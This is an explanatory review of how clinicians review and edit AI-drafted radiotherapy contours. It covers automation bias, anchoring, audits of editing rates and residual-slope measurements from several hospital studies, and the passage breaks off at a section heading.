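# Editing AI drafts and human judgment: the evidence from radiotherapy contouring

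## How AI contours are drafted, edited and approved

Radiotherapy treats cancer by aiming ionising radiation at a tumour, usually from a machine outside the body and in doses spread over days or weeks. About half of cancer patients receive it (Buchner, Osuala and colleagues, 2026, *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy*). Current machines can deliver the dose with millimetre precision, but this is useful only if the tumour's position in the treatment plan is correct. So before treatment, staff outline the tumour region and the healthy organs around it on the slices of a scan. The software that calculates the dose uses these outlines, which are called contours.

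Contouring by hand is slow. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* (Rusanov, Ebert and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of up to 108 minutes for six organs in the head and neck. Hospitals can now buy software that produces the contours automatically. Its unedited output is called the AI draft. A clinician reviews the draft, edits it where necessary and approves it. The approved version is called the edited contour, even if the clinician changed nothing. An unaided contour is one that somebody drew from scratch without seeing a draft.

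Hospitals can store both the AI's draft contour and the edited version, so researchers can measure in millimetres how far the draft swayed the result. This is hard to determine in most other work where people edit an AI's output. Radiotherapy, like many other fields, relies on human approval of the final output as a safeguard. How much protection this gives depends on what happens between drafting and approval.

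### One patient's case

A man with prostate cancer, for example, lies on the scanner table in the position he will hold for treatment, with his bladder and rectum prepared according to the department's protocol. Radiographers take a planning CT, a stack of cross-sectional images a few millimetres apart. The scan then goes to the contouring software, which is now usually a neural network trained on large numbers of scans that people have already contoured. The network assigns each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) to a structure such as the bladder, or to none, and the borders of the labelled regions become the draft. An older, atlas-based method warps a library of contoured scans to fit the new patient's scan and transfers their outlines.

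The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) advises each department to first test a system on its own patients, ideally at least 20 per treatment protocol, and then record which patients it is suitable for. Artificial hips and pacemakers are among its examples of possible exclusions, so a patient with either may never get an AI draft.

The first person to review an AI draft may not be a doctor. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues, 2026) uses records for 626 patients from eight NHS radiotherapy departments, and includes a first reviewer's score for 396 sets of AI-drafted organs. Dosimetrists, who specialise in planning the dose, reviewed 43% of these first, clinical oncologists 38%, and therapeutic radiographers, who deliver the treatment, 14%. Medical physicists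 and advanced practitioners reviewed the rest. When a person had drawn the organs by hand, an oncologist always did the review. The comparison is imperfect because the hand-drawn cases clustered in particular departments, but it suggests that the software changes who does the checking as well as what they check.

The Royal College of Radiologists says the reviewer should check each structure on every slice and in all three planes (from above, from the side and from the front). Viewing all three helps to show whether an outline is complete and consistent, for instance whether it stops too soon or jumps between slices. Display settings also matter, because gas in the bowel can look like abdominal fat with the wrong contrast window. The reviewer starts with the structures where a mistake would affect the dose most, which are the target and whatever lies right beside it.

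AI makes different contouring mistakes from humans. In its guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists lists missing slices, holes in the middle of an organ, bowel outlines that leave out the gas, spinal cords and femoral heads of the wrong length, and failures on unusual anatomy such as a horseshoe kidney. Some are obvious. Others occur in contours with smooth edges and a sensible shape, which the College warns makes them harder to spot.

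A reviewer who disagrees with the draft can edit it with tools much like those in a paint program. A brush adds area, an eraser removes it, and an interpolation tool fills in the slices between two that the reviewer has corrected. If the draft is bad enough, starting again is quicker. In *Novel Autosegmentation Spatial Similarity Metrics Capture the Time Required to Correct Segmentations*, Kiser, Barman and colleagues (2021) timed a medical student correcting drafts of the chest cavity on 329 scans of lung cancer patients. A typical case took about 19 minutes, including loading and saving. Some drafts needed a lot of work because the network that produced them had never trained on patients with lung cancer.

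The Royal College of Radiologists advises reviewers to edit an AI contour only where the change would affect the treatment plan, which makes an untouched contour harder to interpret.

An oncologist or an authorised colleague approves the contours and takes responsibility for them. Planners then add a safety margin around the target for movement and positioning error, and search for an arrangement of beams that covers the target and keeps each organ under its dose limit. In the NHS data of Inverarity and colleagues, the AI typically finished its organ contours on the day of the scan, while people finished theirs a median of four days after it. Review still ended at a median of seven days with or without AI, largely because departments booked review sessions at fixed intervals. First treatment came at a median of 17 days with AI and 15 without, a difference that was not significant. These figures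 are based on calendar dates, so they don't measure how long anyone spent looking at the contours.

### Organs at risk and the clinical target volume

The man's bladder and his clinical target volume pose different problems. The bladder is an organ at risk, a healthy organ near the tumour whose dose must be limited. Its wall is visible on the scan, so people who disagree about its position mostly disagree about what the image shows.

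The clinical target volume (CTV) is the visible tumour plus the nearby tissue likely to hold disease that no scan can show. Buchner and colleagues stress that clinicians have to infer its edge from tumour biology, patterns of lymph drainage, the stage of the cancer and any earlier surgery. A network given only images has most of the information it needs to contour a bladder, but may lack the decisive information for a CTV. The visible tumour falls between these two cases because it appears on the image, but often with blurred borders.

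So far, AI systems have mostly drafted contours of organs at risk. Some also draft targets with fairly standard anatomy, such as the breast, the prostate or lymph node regions. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, commercial systems did not yet outline the visible tumour as of November 2024. Findings about edited bladder contours are therefore weak evidence about edited CTVs, because CTVs depend more on the clinician's judgment and a draft can influence that judgment more.

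### How many departments use AI contouring

The best count of AI contouring comes from the UK, where the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Oncology Census 2025* found that 81% of cancer centres used it for tumours, organs at risk or both. The next most common use of AI was checking treatment plans, at 35% of centres. All centres in Wales used AI for some purpose, compared with 83% in England, 60% in Scotland and 50% in Northern Ireland. Of the centres with AI contouring, 76% said it had reduced their workload.

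The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that all UK heads of service answered the census, and compares the 81% with 63% a year earlier. Use has probably grown, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. A briefing by the Royal College of Radiologists (2025) described the 63% as the share of centres that had deployed AI tools "within the past year", whereas the 81% counts any tool in use, however old.

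Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. Sohn, Knill and colleagues (2026), in *ROECSG report*, surveyed radiotherapy professionals through a mailing list and a professional meeting in the United States between July and November 2025. Of 80 respondents, 68 used AI, 60 of them for contouring. People interested in the subject are more likely to answer such surveys, and the researchers think the figure is inflated. In German-speaking countries, about two thirds of the 163 respondents to the survey *Contouring in transition* used AI contouring routinely, mostly for organs at risk.

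### Why there is often no single true contour

Two oncologists who contour the same scan independently will draw different lines, and so will one oncologist who contours it twice. Buchner and colleagues attribute the differences to ambiguous boundaries and personal style, and find them considerably larger for CTVs than for organs at risk. National review projects have reported marked differences in CTVs between centres. Shared contouring guidelines reduce these differences substantially but don't eliminate them.

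This makes a draft's error hard to measure. If the draft and a hand-drawn contour lie 3 mm apart, either could be wrong, or both could fall within the range that competent clinicians would accept. The Royal College of Radiologists calls manual contours only a surrogate for the truth, and suggests judging AI contours against the usual variation between clinicians.

Researchers get around the problem by building a reference contour. Several experts can discuss and agree on one contour, or at least two clinicians can independently check an existing one. A statistical method called STAPLE uses several people's contours to simultaneously estimate the region most likely to be correct and how reliable each contributor is. It gives more weight to contributors whose contours better match its current estimate of that region. None of these methods corrects a habit that all the experts share, so the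 reference will have it too.

Some studies have no reference contour. The systematic review *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* includes one by Hoque and colleagues, in which two oncologists edited the same drafts for 20 prostate patients, with no consensus contour for comparison. In another study in the review, by Lucido and colleagues, two head and neck specialists created a gold standard for 19 patients. Clinicians who edit the same draft tend to produce more similar contours, and without a reference nobody can tell whether those contours agree because they match the organ or because they stay close to the draft.

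### Measuring the gap between two contours

Four measures come up throughout this literature. The Dice coefficient is the overlap between two contours, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). For regions A and B,

Dice = 2 × (area or volume shared by A and B) ÷ (A + B).

Surface Dice compares only the borders of the two contours. It is the share of the two surfaces that lie within a set distance of each other, such as 3 mm, so smaller differences don't lower the score. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any point on either surface to the nearest point on the other. Because one stray voxel can dominate it, many studies use the 95th percentile of these distances instead (HD95). Added path length is the length of border in the corrected contour that was absent from the draft, or roughly how much line the editor had to draw.

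An invented example shows how much these can differ. On one slice, an organ is a square with 60 mm sides, plus a strip 6 mm wide and 20 mm long that sticks out towards the tumour. One draft matches the square exactly but misses the strip. Another includes the strip but runs 1 mm inside the true border all the way round.

| Measure | Draft without the tongue | Draft 1 mm too small all round |
|---|---|---|
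| Dice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Surface Dice (3 mm) | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Hausdorff distance | 20 mm | 1.4 mm |
| Added path length | 46 mm | 280 mm, or 0 with a 3 mm tolerance |

The draft with the dangerous mistake gets the higher Dice score. The tongue has an area of 120 square millimetres against 3,600 for the square, so losing it barely reduces the overlap, even though the planning software would then treat that piece of organ as tissue it need not spare. The effect is worse over a whole organ. If the organ spans 30 slices and the tongue appears on only one, Dice for the draft that misses it rises to 0.999 and HD95 falls to zero. The plain Hausdorff distance is still 20 mm, but in real scans many harmless differences also raise it. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that whole-organ measures will probably miss rare, local errors in large organs, and that looking at the contours remains the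 main way to find them.

Dice also predicts editing time poorly. In the 329 timed corrections of Kiser and colleagues, the rank correlation with correction time was 0.69 for added path length, −0.48 for surface Dice with no tolerance (more agreement went with less time), and only −0.25 for ordinary Dice. Buchner and colleagues describe a smaller study of 20 lung cancer patients in which the measures came in the same order. Rusanov and colleagues note that Dice is still the most widely reported measure, but a high Dice between a draft and its edited contour is weak evidence that the clinician had nothing important to fix. All four measures also give a millimetre of difference the same weight whether it is beside the tumour or far away from it.

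### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring is the pull of a starting value or draft on the final judgment, which leads people to correct it too little. Suppose the draft puts a border 6 mm too far out. The clinician notices, moves it in by 4 mm and decides that it looks right. A third of the error remains, even though she was paying attention. The Royal College of Radiologists points out that the same person might judge a draft differently if she had contoured the scan herself first.

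Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence calls for. The Royal College of Radiologists defines it more strongly, as favouring the system's output despite evidence or knowledge that it is wrong. Buchner and colleagues think the risk is particularly relevant in contouring because the draft already looks complete and plausible when the reviewer first sees it.

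A reviewer can both check a draft too little and adjust from the wrong starting point, but these problems call for different remedies. More time might help a reviewer who barely looked. One who looked carefully but adjusted from the wrong starting point may need to form her own view before she sees the draft.

Human-factors researchers divide the mistakes that come from automation bias into errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them to. For example, a draft might end the spinal cord several slices early, and the reviewer, seeing no line on the remaining slices, adds none. In an error of commission, a person accepts something the machine got wrong, such as a lung contour that includes part of the windpipe. Some contouring errors, such as a border 4 mm too tight, could be either.

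### Three readings of an approved draft

Suppose the man's approved rectum contour is identical to the AI draft. The hospital has two matching files and a signature, and there are at least three possible explanations for them.

- **Independent judgment.** The clinician worked out where the border was, and the draft happened to agree.
- **Knowing acceptance.** She saw that the draft was a little off, decided that it wouldn't affect the plan, and left it.
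- **The draft decided.** She would have approved a noticeably different contour just as readily.

One clinician could do all three in a single sitting, on different organs. When the draft is accurate, all three would produce the same approved contour, so only cases where the draft is wrong can show which one the clinician did.

Independence from the draft's errors is the first thing to look for. The residual slope is the share of the draft's error still present after editing. Across many cases, researchers can fit

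error after editing = constant + slope × error in the draft,

with both errors in millimetres from the reference and with a sign for inward or outward. A slope of 0 means the final contour is independent of the draft's error. A slope of 1 means that none of it gets corrected, and the clinician above who fixed 4 mm out of 6 would contribute to a slope of about a third.

A faint border can mislead the software and the clinician in the same direction, so their errors would be correlated even if the clinician had never seen the draft. To rule this out, a study needs to collect unaided contours of the same scans, or give comparable clinicians different drafts of one scan and check whether their final contours diverge.

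A high slope argues against independent judgment but is compatible with both of the other explanations, which differ in whether the clinician knew the error was there. Researchers can test this with a planted error, a deliberate mistake put into a draft to see whether reviewers catch it. The Royal College of Radiologists mentions deliberately introduced errors as one way to assess bias. The usual result is a miss rate, the share of errors in the drafts that reviewers leave uncorrected. This includes harmless errors that a clinician saw and sensibly left, so a good study either asks reviewers to mark what they noticed or plants errors that would clearly change the dose. The pattern of edits can also help show whether clinicians knew about the errors. Someone who accepts errors knowingly should fix them where the dose falls off steeply next to an organ and tolerate them elsewhere. If errors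 survive equally in both places, knowing acceptance is an implausible explanation.

Finally, the clinician must have had the skill and time to decide otherwise. A clinician who couldn't have drawn the rectum unaided has little to compare the draft with, and one who has two minutes to review twenty organs has little chance to use her knowledge. The Royal College of Radiologists treats reviewing and drawing as separate skills and wants reviewers to have both. It also wants them to have protected time for reviewing and perhaps to contour some cases by hand to stay in practice. Skill can be measured by comparing a reviewer's unaided contours with a reference, and time by logging how long each structure was open on the screen. The date stamps in the NHS evaluation by Inverarity and colleagues are too coarse to measure that time, and a signature alone records neither skill nor time.

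## How much clinicians change AI contours, and how this shifts over time

In routine use, clinicians leave many AI contours unchanged and usually move the rest by only a millimetre or two. In several departments, they also edit less over time. Hospitals can measure these edits with a script that compares each stored draft with the version a clinician approved. This is practical to do for every patient, but it only records how far a line moved, so researchers disagree about what less editing means.

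### Small edits, and a few large ones

Two Dutch hospitals ran early audits of neural-network contouring. *Assessment of manual adjustment performed in clinical practice following deep learning contouring* (Brouwer, Boukerroui and colleagues, 2020) compared drafts with approved contours for 103 head and neck patients in Groningen over 12 months. The median distance between the draft and approved surfaces was under 2 mm for every organ. Most edits enlarged the contour. Brouwer and colleagues suspect that a network trained on many people's contours averages and smooths them, which shrinks the result.

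Some edits were far larger. Radiographers moved over a third of the points on the spinal cord's surface by 10 mm or more, mostly at its lower end. The department's guideline normally ends the cord contour at a particular vertebra in the upper back, but some radiographers had drawn it down the whole length of the scan. Others had mistakenly included the lips in the contour for the lining of the cheek. So some of the biggest differences in the audit arose because people departed from the guideline, and the draft may have been closer to it. The software also had faults, such as deleting small detached pieces of the jaw, which was fixed as a result of the audit.

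*Real-world analysis of manual editing of deep learning contouring in the thorax* (Vaassen, Boukerroui and colleagues, 2022) covered 350 lung cancer and 362 breast cancer patients in Maastricht. The median edit was under 1 mm for each organ, again with large changes in particular places. For some organs, the draft skipped one to three slices at a time, and interpolation filled the gaps. Staff made fewer adjustments on the interpolated slices than a simulation without gaps implied. The amount of editing therefore seems to depend partly on how the software presents a draft, even if the draft's accuracy stays the same.

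More recent figures from Aarhus in Denmark look similar. In *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), from the congress of the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO), Holm and colleagues describe 288 head and neck patients whose AI contours oncologists had reviewed and corrected. They set limits on how far an approved contour could differ from its draft, such as a surface Dice of 0.9 at 2 mm for critical organs. For most organs, under 2% of contours fell outside the limits, but about 20% did for the pharyngeal constrictors, the thin muscles used in swallowing. Holm and colleagues attribute this mostly to the difficulty of correcting a structure so thin compared with a voxel, where a tiny change can look like a major disagreement.

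### A rise in untouched contours

The largest of these audits comes from Imperial College Healthcare, an NHS trust in London. Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation*, followed 1,255 patients over 18 months. About 40 people did the contouring, including oncologists, dosimetrists and physicists, and few people left or joined during the audit. Every two months a script calculated the surface Dice between each draft and its approved version, with a 3 mm tolerance, and counted the approved contours that were geometrically identical to their drafts. The audit covered only organs for which the treatment protocol set a dose limit.

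In the first two months, staff left 21.5% of contours untouched. By the end of the audit they left 40% untouched, and mean surface Dice had risen from 0.87 to 0.97.

Part of this change came from three adjustments that reduced the need for editing. After two months the trust changed its practice for contouring the femoral heads to match the software, which included the neck of the bone. After about four months it set the software to enlarge the spinal cord contour by 1 mm, because staff found the drafts too tight. After about six months the vendor improved the heart contour, which had been stopping too low.

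When Mason and colleagues left those organs out, the untouched share still rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%, but mean surface Dice stayed about the same. If a clinician stops shifting bladder walls by 2 mm, for example, the untouched share rises, but surface Dice doesn't change because the shift was within the tolerance. The figures therefore suggest that the edits clinicians stopped making were mostly small, and that they kept making large ones at much the same rate.

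However, an edit can also be small because it covers little area. Correcting a 10 mm error across 1% of an organ's surface lowers surface Dice only to about 0.99. If staff stopped making such corrections, even next to the tumour, the average surface Dice would hardly change.

A change in the mix of patients may also have helped to keep the untouched share high in later periods, though it came too late to explain the main rise, which followed the first two months. From the fourth two-month period onwards, the trust used different software for simple prostate cases because it had a limited number of licences. These cases involve the bladder and rectum, whose contours staff rarely left untouched, so removing them would raise the average even if nobody changed their habits.

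The organs differed enormously:

| Organ | Contours | Left untouched | Mean surface Dice, all contours | Mean surface Dice, changed contours only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal canal | 301 | 83% | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Kidney | 259 | 69% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Lung | 671 | 62% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Small bowel | 127 | 38% | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Femoral head | 1,156 | 36% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Bladder | 563 | 15% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
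| Rectum | 523 | 10% | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The first four columns come from Mason and colleagues. The last is estimated from them, using the fact that an untouched contour has a surface Dice of exactly 1. Staff changed 85% of bladder contours but moved very little of their surface beyond the 3 mm tolerance. They changed a smaller share of small bowel contours, but moved about a fifth of the surface by more than 3 mm in those they changed. The bladder drafts therefore look worse than the bowel drafts when judged by the share of contours changed, but much better when judged by the size of the changes.

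Staff gave two reasons for editing less. The drafts followed published guidelines closely, so local practice had become more standardised around them. Staff had also stopped editing where changes would not affect the treatment plan. The spinal canal fits the second reason, because the software outlined its full length and users got used to leaving the parts far from the target unedited.

Both reasons are plausible, but a clinician who had gradually started checking less might sincerely give the same ones. Mason and colleagues think the change was probably a combination of automation bias and conscious decision, but they don't know. They raise automation bias specifically for the proximal bronchus (the large airways near the centre of the chest), where editing also fell. There were only 27 of those contours in 18 months, so that drop could easily be due to chance.

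Mason and colleagues looked into the unusually large edits flagged by the audit's script. The cases included a patient with transplanted kidneys, a bladder of 2.5 cubic centimetres, and oesophagus drafts that covered only the lower part of the organ. In every flagged case, staff had corrected the draft or the problem had no clinical impact, so reviewers do catch some gross failures. But this method can only find a bad draft if somebody edited it. A draft with a serious error that nobody noticed would have a surface Dice of 1, the same score as a draft that needed no edits.

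### Differences between reviewers

The Imperial figures pool everyone's work, so a few people could have almost stopped editing without noticeably changing the average. *Monitoring Variations in the Use of Automated Contouring Software* (Nealon, Han and Kry, 2024) looked at individual dosimetrists at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, using contours from 500 head and neck patients and control charts, a method from factory quality control.

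A control chart plots a measurement over time with limits drawn around its usual value, in this case three standard deviations either side. If editors normally add 40 mm of new line to a parotid gland (a salivary gland in front of the ear), with a standard deviation of 15 mm, the upper limit is 85 mm, and a contour with 120 mm of new line would prompt an investigation. The lower limit would be −5 mm, which is impossible, so this chart could never flag a contour for having too little editing.

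To address this, Nealon and colleagues also charted moving means, which smooth out differences between patients. In the invented example, the mean of 25 independent contours would have a standard deviation of 3 mm, with limits at 31 and 49 mm. A dosimetrist whose average fell from 40 to 28 mm would cross the lower limit, even though none of her individual contours looked odd.

The rate of major edits flagged by the charts of individual contours ranged from 1.0% for the brain to 11% for the left optic nerve. Causes included patients in unexpected positions, departures from standard practice, and dosimetrists who disliked the software's contouring style. One dosimetrist edited more than the others across all organs.

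Editing fell over time in 27 (18%) of 150 moving-mean charts for five dosimetrists, a pattern Nealon and colleagues describe as "possibly corresponding to automation bias". The charts cover each combination of dosimetrist, organ (15) and measure (two), so many probably reflect the same change. For example, someone who starts editing eyes less will tend to have falling charts for the left and right eye on both measures. Editing also varies by chance, so the 27 falling charts are stronger evidence of a real decline if few charts rose. They are still a reason to look at particular people and organs, which a department-wide average can't identify.

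Mason and colleagues saw little change at Imperial after the first two months. They suggest that their drafts needed only minor editing, so editing had less room to decline. Pooling data from 40 users could also explain the difference.

Editing didn't fall everywhere. A team monitoring prostate contours, in ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART I* (2026), found no trend over time. Clinicians made minor or no changes in most cases, and made major edits to only four bladders and one rectum. Editing varied between clinicians, mainly on the femoral heads. However, the team tracked ordinary Dice, which would barely change with small edits like those that disappeared at Imperial.

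Reviewers may not have a fixed tendency to edit a lot or a little. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, four oncologists edited AI contours of the prostate CTV and the rectum. The oncologist who changed the CTV most, with a median surface Dice of 0.91 against the draft, changed the rectum least, at 0.97. The differences between the four were small, but a single score per person would have hidden this variation between structures.

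### Routine use compared with testing

*Detecting Automation Bias in AI Autocontouring*, by Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues, compares routine editing with editing during commissioning, the testing a department does before it puts a system into service. The study covered more than 400 patients from 2023 and 2024 at the German Oncology Center in Cyprus, where four radiographers reviewed the organ contours. For 13 of 14 structures, the approved contours were closer to the AI drafts in routine use than they had been at commissioning. On the brain, only one of the four radiographers made corrections similar to those at commissioning.

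In July 2024 Doolan and colleagues showed the radiographers their interim results, hoping to reduce automation bias. Over the next ten days one radiographer's average surface Dice fell from 0.95 to 0.66. The researchers take this as a sign of less automation bias.

The drop shows that feedback can change behaviour quickly, but it is hard to say whether the contours improved, because Doolan and colleagues did not compare them with a reference. A surface Dice of 0.66 means that about a third of the surface lay outside the tolerance. If those edits were right, this radiographer may have been approving some badly wrong contours before the feedback. If they were unnecessary, the radiographer had learned to redraw acceptable contours in order to look careful. Ten days is also short enough that a few difficult patients could have pulled the average down.

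The commissioning baseline is also questionable. It came from an earlier study of five commercial systems, so the patients, reviewers and instructions may have been different. People who know they are testing a product may also correct things they would sensibly ignore in routine work.

Two of the researchers, Djamal Boukerroui and Mark Gooding, work for Inpictura, which makes the monitoring product the department used, so they have a commercial interest in showing that departments need monitoring. Both also co-wrote the Groningen and Maastricht audits. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but much of the evidence on routine editing comes from a small group of people.

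Bakx, van der Sangen and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of the use of a clinically implemented deep learning segmentation model*, timed staff at a hospital in Eindhoven as they checked and corrected AI contours for breast cancer patients, first in a pilot study and then in routine use. Results for organs and targets changed in opposite directions. For the heart, lungs, oesophagus and upper arm bone, the work took just under 8 minutes in the pilot and just under 7 in routine use, but the difference was not significant. Bakx and colleagues think radiographers were making fewer corrections because they trusted the software more.

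Checking and correcting the targets took longer, about 30 minutes in the clinic and 17 in the pilot for patients whose CTV included all four lymph node levels. Bakx and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the two to information missing from the pilot. In the clinic, oncologists could consult extra scans and the surgical and pathology reports to work out which nodes were involved. A pilot that supplies only the planning scan may therefore underestimate how much work a CTV needs.

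Contours drawn before the software arrived provide another kind of baseline. *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring* covers three groups of rectal cancer patients, from before a system's introduction, after it, and after an update to the model. The groups were similar in age, sex, stage and tumour position. The mean Dice between the software's contours and the clinicians' final contours rose from 0.80 before the introduction to 0.88 afterwards for organs at risk. For the CTV it went from 0.87 to 0.88, which was not significant. An audit that began when the software arrived would not have shown the rise for the organs.

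### Experts and juniors

In a study from Bangladesh, experienced clinicians edited AI contours less than juniors did. If editing mainly reflected skill at spotting errors, they should have edited more. Ahmed, Sanjid and colleagues (2026), in *BAT-RM*, tested a new contouring system for cervical cancer with 13 oncologists from three hospitals. Each contoured the same 100 cases with and without the AI draft, in random order and at least four weeks apart. The system drafted the visible tumour and the CTV as well as the organs.

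| | Experts (20 years or more) | Seniors (10 to 19 years) | Juniors (under 10 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slices edited per case | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Time with the AI draft | 12 minutes | 18 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Time without it | 49 minutes | 94 minutes | 152 minutes |

Experts made no edits in 67% of cases, and juniors made none in 32%. The tumour and the CTV together accounted for 73% of edits.

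Ahmed and colleagues scored contours by intersection over union, the overlap between two contours divided by the total region they cover. Against the reference, the unedited drafts averaged 0.947, while experts working unaided averaged 0.980 and juniors 0.899. So when a junior disagreed with the draft, the draft was often better. Experts' disagreements were more likely to be real corrections, yet experts made fewer edits. Perhaps they recognised which differences didn't matter, or were quicker to accept a draft that looked good.

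The study can't settle this because its numbers conflict. With the AI draft, experts' final contours had an average score of 0.986. If experts left 67% of cases untouched, and those drafts were of average quality, the other third would have to average about 1.07, which is above the maximum possible score of 1. Even if experts left only the best drafts untouched, the numbers would still conflict, because the drafts' scores varied too little (a standard deviation of 0.022). Ahmed and colleagues also report the same three percentages (1.4%, 4.2% and 14.3%) for major edits and for how often each group consulted a colleague, which looks like a copying error. The order of the three groups may well be right, but the exact amounts of editing are doubtful.

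### Why the amount of editing is ambiguous

Clinicians may leave a contour unchanged because it is correct, because they noticed its flaws and accepted them, or because they barely examined it. An edit may fix an error, reflect personal style or make the contour worse. At Imperial, Mason and colleagues found a few airway and heart contours that someone had edited incorrectly.

Rita Simões and colleagues at the Netherlands Cancer Institute checked directly whether the amount of editing is related to contour quality. Boukerroui and Gooding were again co-authors of the study, which appeared in ESTRO's 2026 abstract book. It included 195 head and neck patients and the five radiographers who had edited the most cases. For each radiographer and each of four structures, the researchers picked the contours with the least, median and most editing. All five radiographers then judged whether each contour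 was clinically acceptable, without knowing whose it was. If all three contours were acceptable, the score was 3.

The radiographer who edited the left parotid gland least got the lowest score for it, 2.2. Another edited the oral cavity unusually extensively and also scored 2.2 for it. The best-rated radiographer scored between 2.8 and 3.0 on every structure. Simões and colleagues conclude that both too little and too much editing were associated with lower acceptability. This evidence is weak because it comes from five people who each contributed three contours per structure, and the judges were colleagues who all worked from the same software's drafts. But it weakens the assumption that reviewers who edit more are safer.

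An audit can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. Anna and Ben each review 100 drafts, of which 20 contain an error that would harm the treatment plan and 80 are sound. Each changes 30 drafts.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts changed | 30 | 30 |
| Harmful errors corrected | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Sound drafts changed anyway | 12 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 70% |

Their edits could even be the same average size. In general,

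share of drafts changed = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × u,

where p is the share of drafts with a harmful error, m is the miss rate and u is the share of sound drafts that the reviewer changes anyway. For Anna this is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15, and for Ben it is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3. Both come to 0.30. The audit measures the left-hand side, and a department that knows only this one number can't work out the three unknowns on the right. The formula is also generous to the reviewer, since it assumes that anyone who changes a faulty draft fixes the fault. In practice someone might tidy the top of a rectum contour and miss a mistake at the bottom.

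A falling edit rate has the same problem. A year later, Anna and Ben now each change only 20 drafts in 100, though the drafts are no better. Anna has dropped ten of her unnecessary edits and still corrects 18 of the 20 harmful errors. Ben has dropped six unnecessary edits and four real corrections, so he now misses 18 of the 20. Their declines would look identical on a control chart, even though Anna has learned where editing wastes time, as the staff at Imperial say they did, and Ben's editing has become less safe.

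The edit rate could also fall because p fell, as it presumably did for the heart contour at Imperial after the vendor's update. To tell these explanations apart, a department has to identify the wrong drafts without relying on the reviewer's edits, using either contours drawn without AI or errors planted in the drafts.

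## How an AI draft pulls the edited contour toward its own errors

When researchers know where the border should be, they can use the residual slope to measure how much of a draft's error survives editing. If reviewers have no general habit of drawing too large or too small, the constant drops out of the equation, and adding a term for noise gives:

error after editing = residual slope × error in the draft + noise

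The noise is the variation between reviewers, or between one reviewer's attempts, such as an unsteady brush stroke or a different reading of a blurred edge. It moves some borders out and others in, so it tends to cancel over many reviewers. The slope term doesn't cancel, because everyone who starts from the same draft starts with the same error.

### The Essen bladder study

In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) measured the residual slope at University Hospital Essen in Germany. They studied online adaptive radiotherapy, in which staff adjust the treatment plan at each session while the patient lies on the treatment table. This is useful for the bladder, which changes shape as it fills. Software transfers the CTV from an earlier scan to the new one, and a physician corrects it.

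In the study, 13 physicians corrected CTVs that software had carried over from a scan at the start of a session to a second scan later in that session. They saw both scans side by side and had to make the new contour enclose the same anatomy as the old one. Unlike usual CTV contouring, this task had a correct answer, because the physicians didn't have to judge how far the cancer might have spread.

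Three methods produced the drafts. One algorithm deformed the old contour to fit the new positions of the bladder and rectum, which an AI tool had outlined. Another used those outlines and the brightness of the images. The third copied the old contour across. Only part of the drafting used AI, so the study is better evidence about computer-made drafts in general than about neural networks in particular.

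Each physician worked through the same ten cases in three sessions spread over three months. Each time, the cases came with a different method's draft, in random order, and the physicians didn't know which method had produced it. They had up to 100 minutes for the ten cases, so extreme haste is unlikely to explain the results. Which draft a physician had seen in the previous session made no detectable difference.

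Two of the researchers, who did none of the contouring, screened 213 treatment sessions for places where the first deforming algorithm's border lay more than 5 mm inside the second's. They chose 13 test segments, small patches of the CTV's surface near landmarks such as the pubic bones or calcium deposits in the prostate. They then lined up the landmarks on the two scans and copied the correct position of each patch from the first scan to the second, so the correct answers didn't depend on anyone's reading of the second scan. The first algorithm was less accurate than the second in 11 of the 13 segments, so most of the large errors left out part of the target.

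Guberina and colleagues compared 169 pairs of edited contours (13 physicians × 13 segments), with one contour in each pair edited from the better draft and one from the worse. The worse draft led to the worse final contour in 151 pairs (89%), whereas about half would be expected if the draft had no influence. The proportion was similar whether the two drafts were more or less than 7 mm apart, and it didn't differ detectably between physicians.

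In 119 of the 169 pairs, the physicians moved the worse draft further than the better one, so they had clearly noticed something wrong, but they didn't move it far enough. People can therefore edit a draft heavily and still be anchored by it. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) raises the same concern about people labelling videos, who left only 24% of the AI's segments unchanged but may still have built their labels around the structure it proposed.

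The average residual slope was 0.70. It varied a lot between physicians, with these consequences for a draft that is 10 mm out:

| | Residual slope | Error left after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Physician who corrected most | 0.43 | 4.3 mm |
| Average | 0.70 | 7.0 mm |
| Physician who corrected least | 1.03 | 10.3 mm |

The highest slope is statistically indistinguishable from 1, the value expected if this physician's edits removed none of the error on average. Individual results scattered around the predicted values with a standard deviation of 2.0 mm. If the scatter was roughly normal, an average physician who starts with a 10 mm error would finish 5 to 9 mm from the correct position about two thirds of the time and within 3 mm only about 2% of the time.

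Experience helped a little. Compared with physicians who had less than two years of contouring experience, those with two to four years had slopes 0.13 lower, and those with over four years had slopes 0.12 lower. On a 10 mm error, either difference is just over a millimetre. The gap between the best and worst individuals was about five times as large as the effect of experience.

### Why thirteen opinions were little better than one

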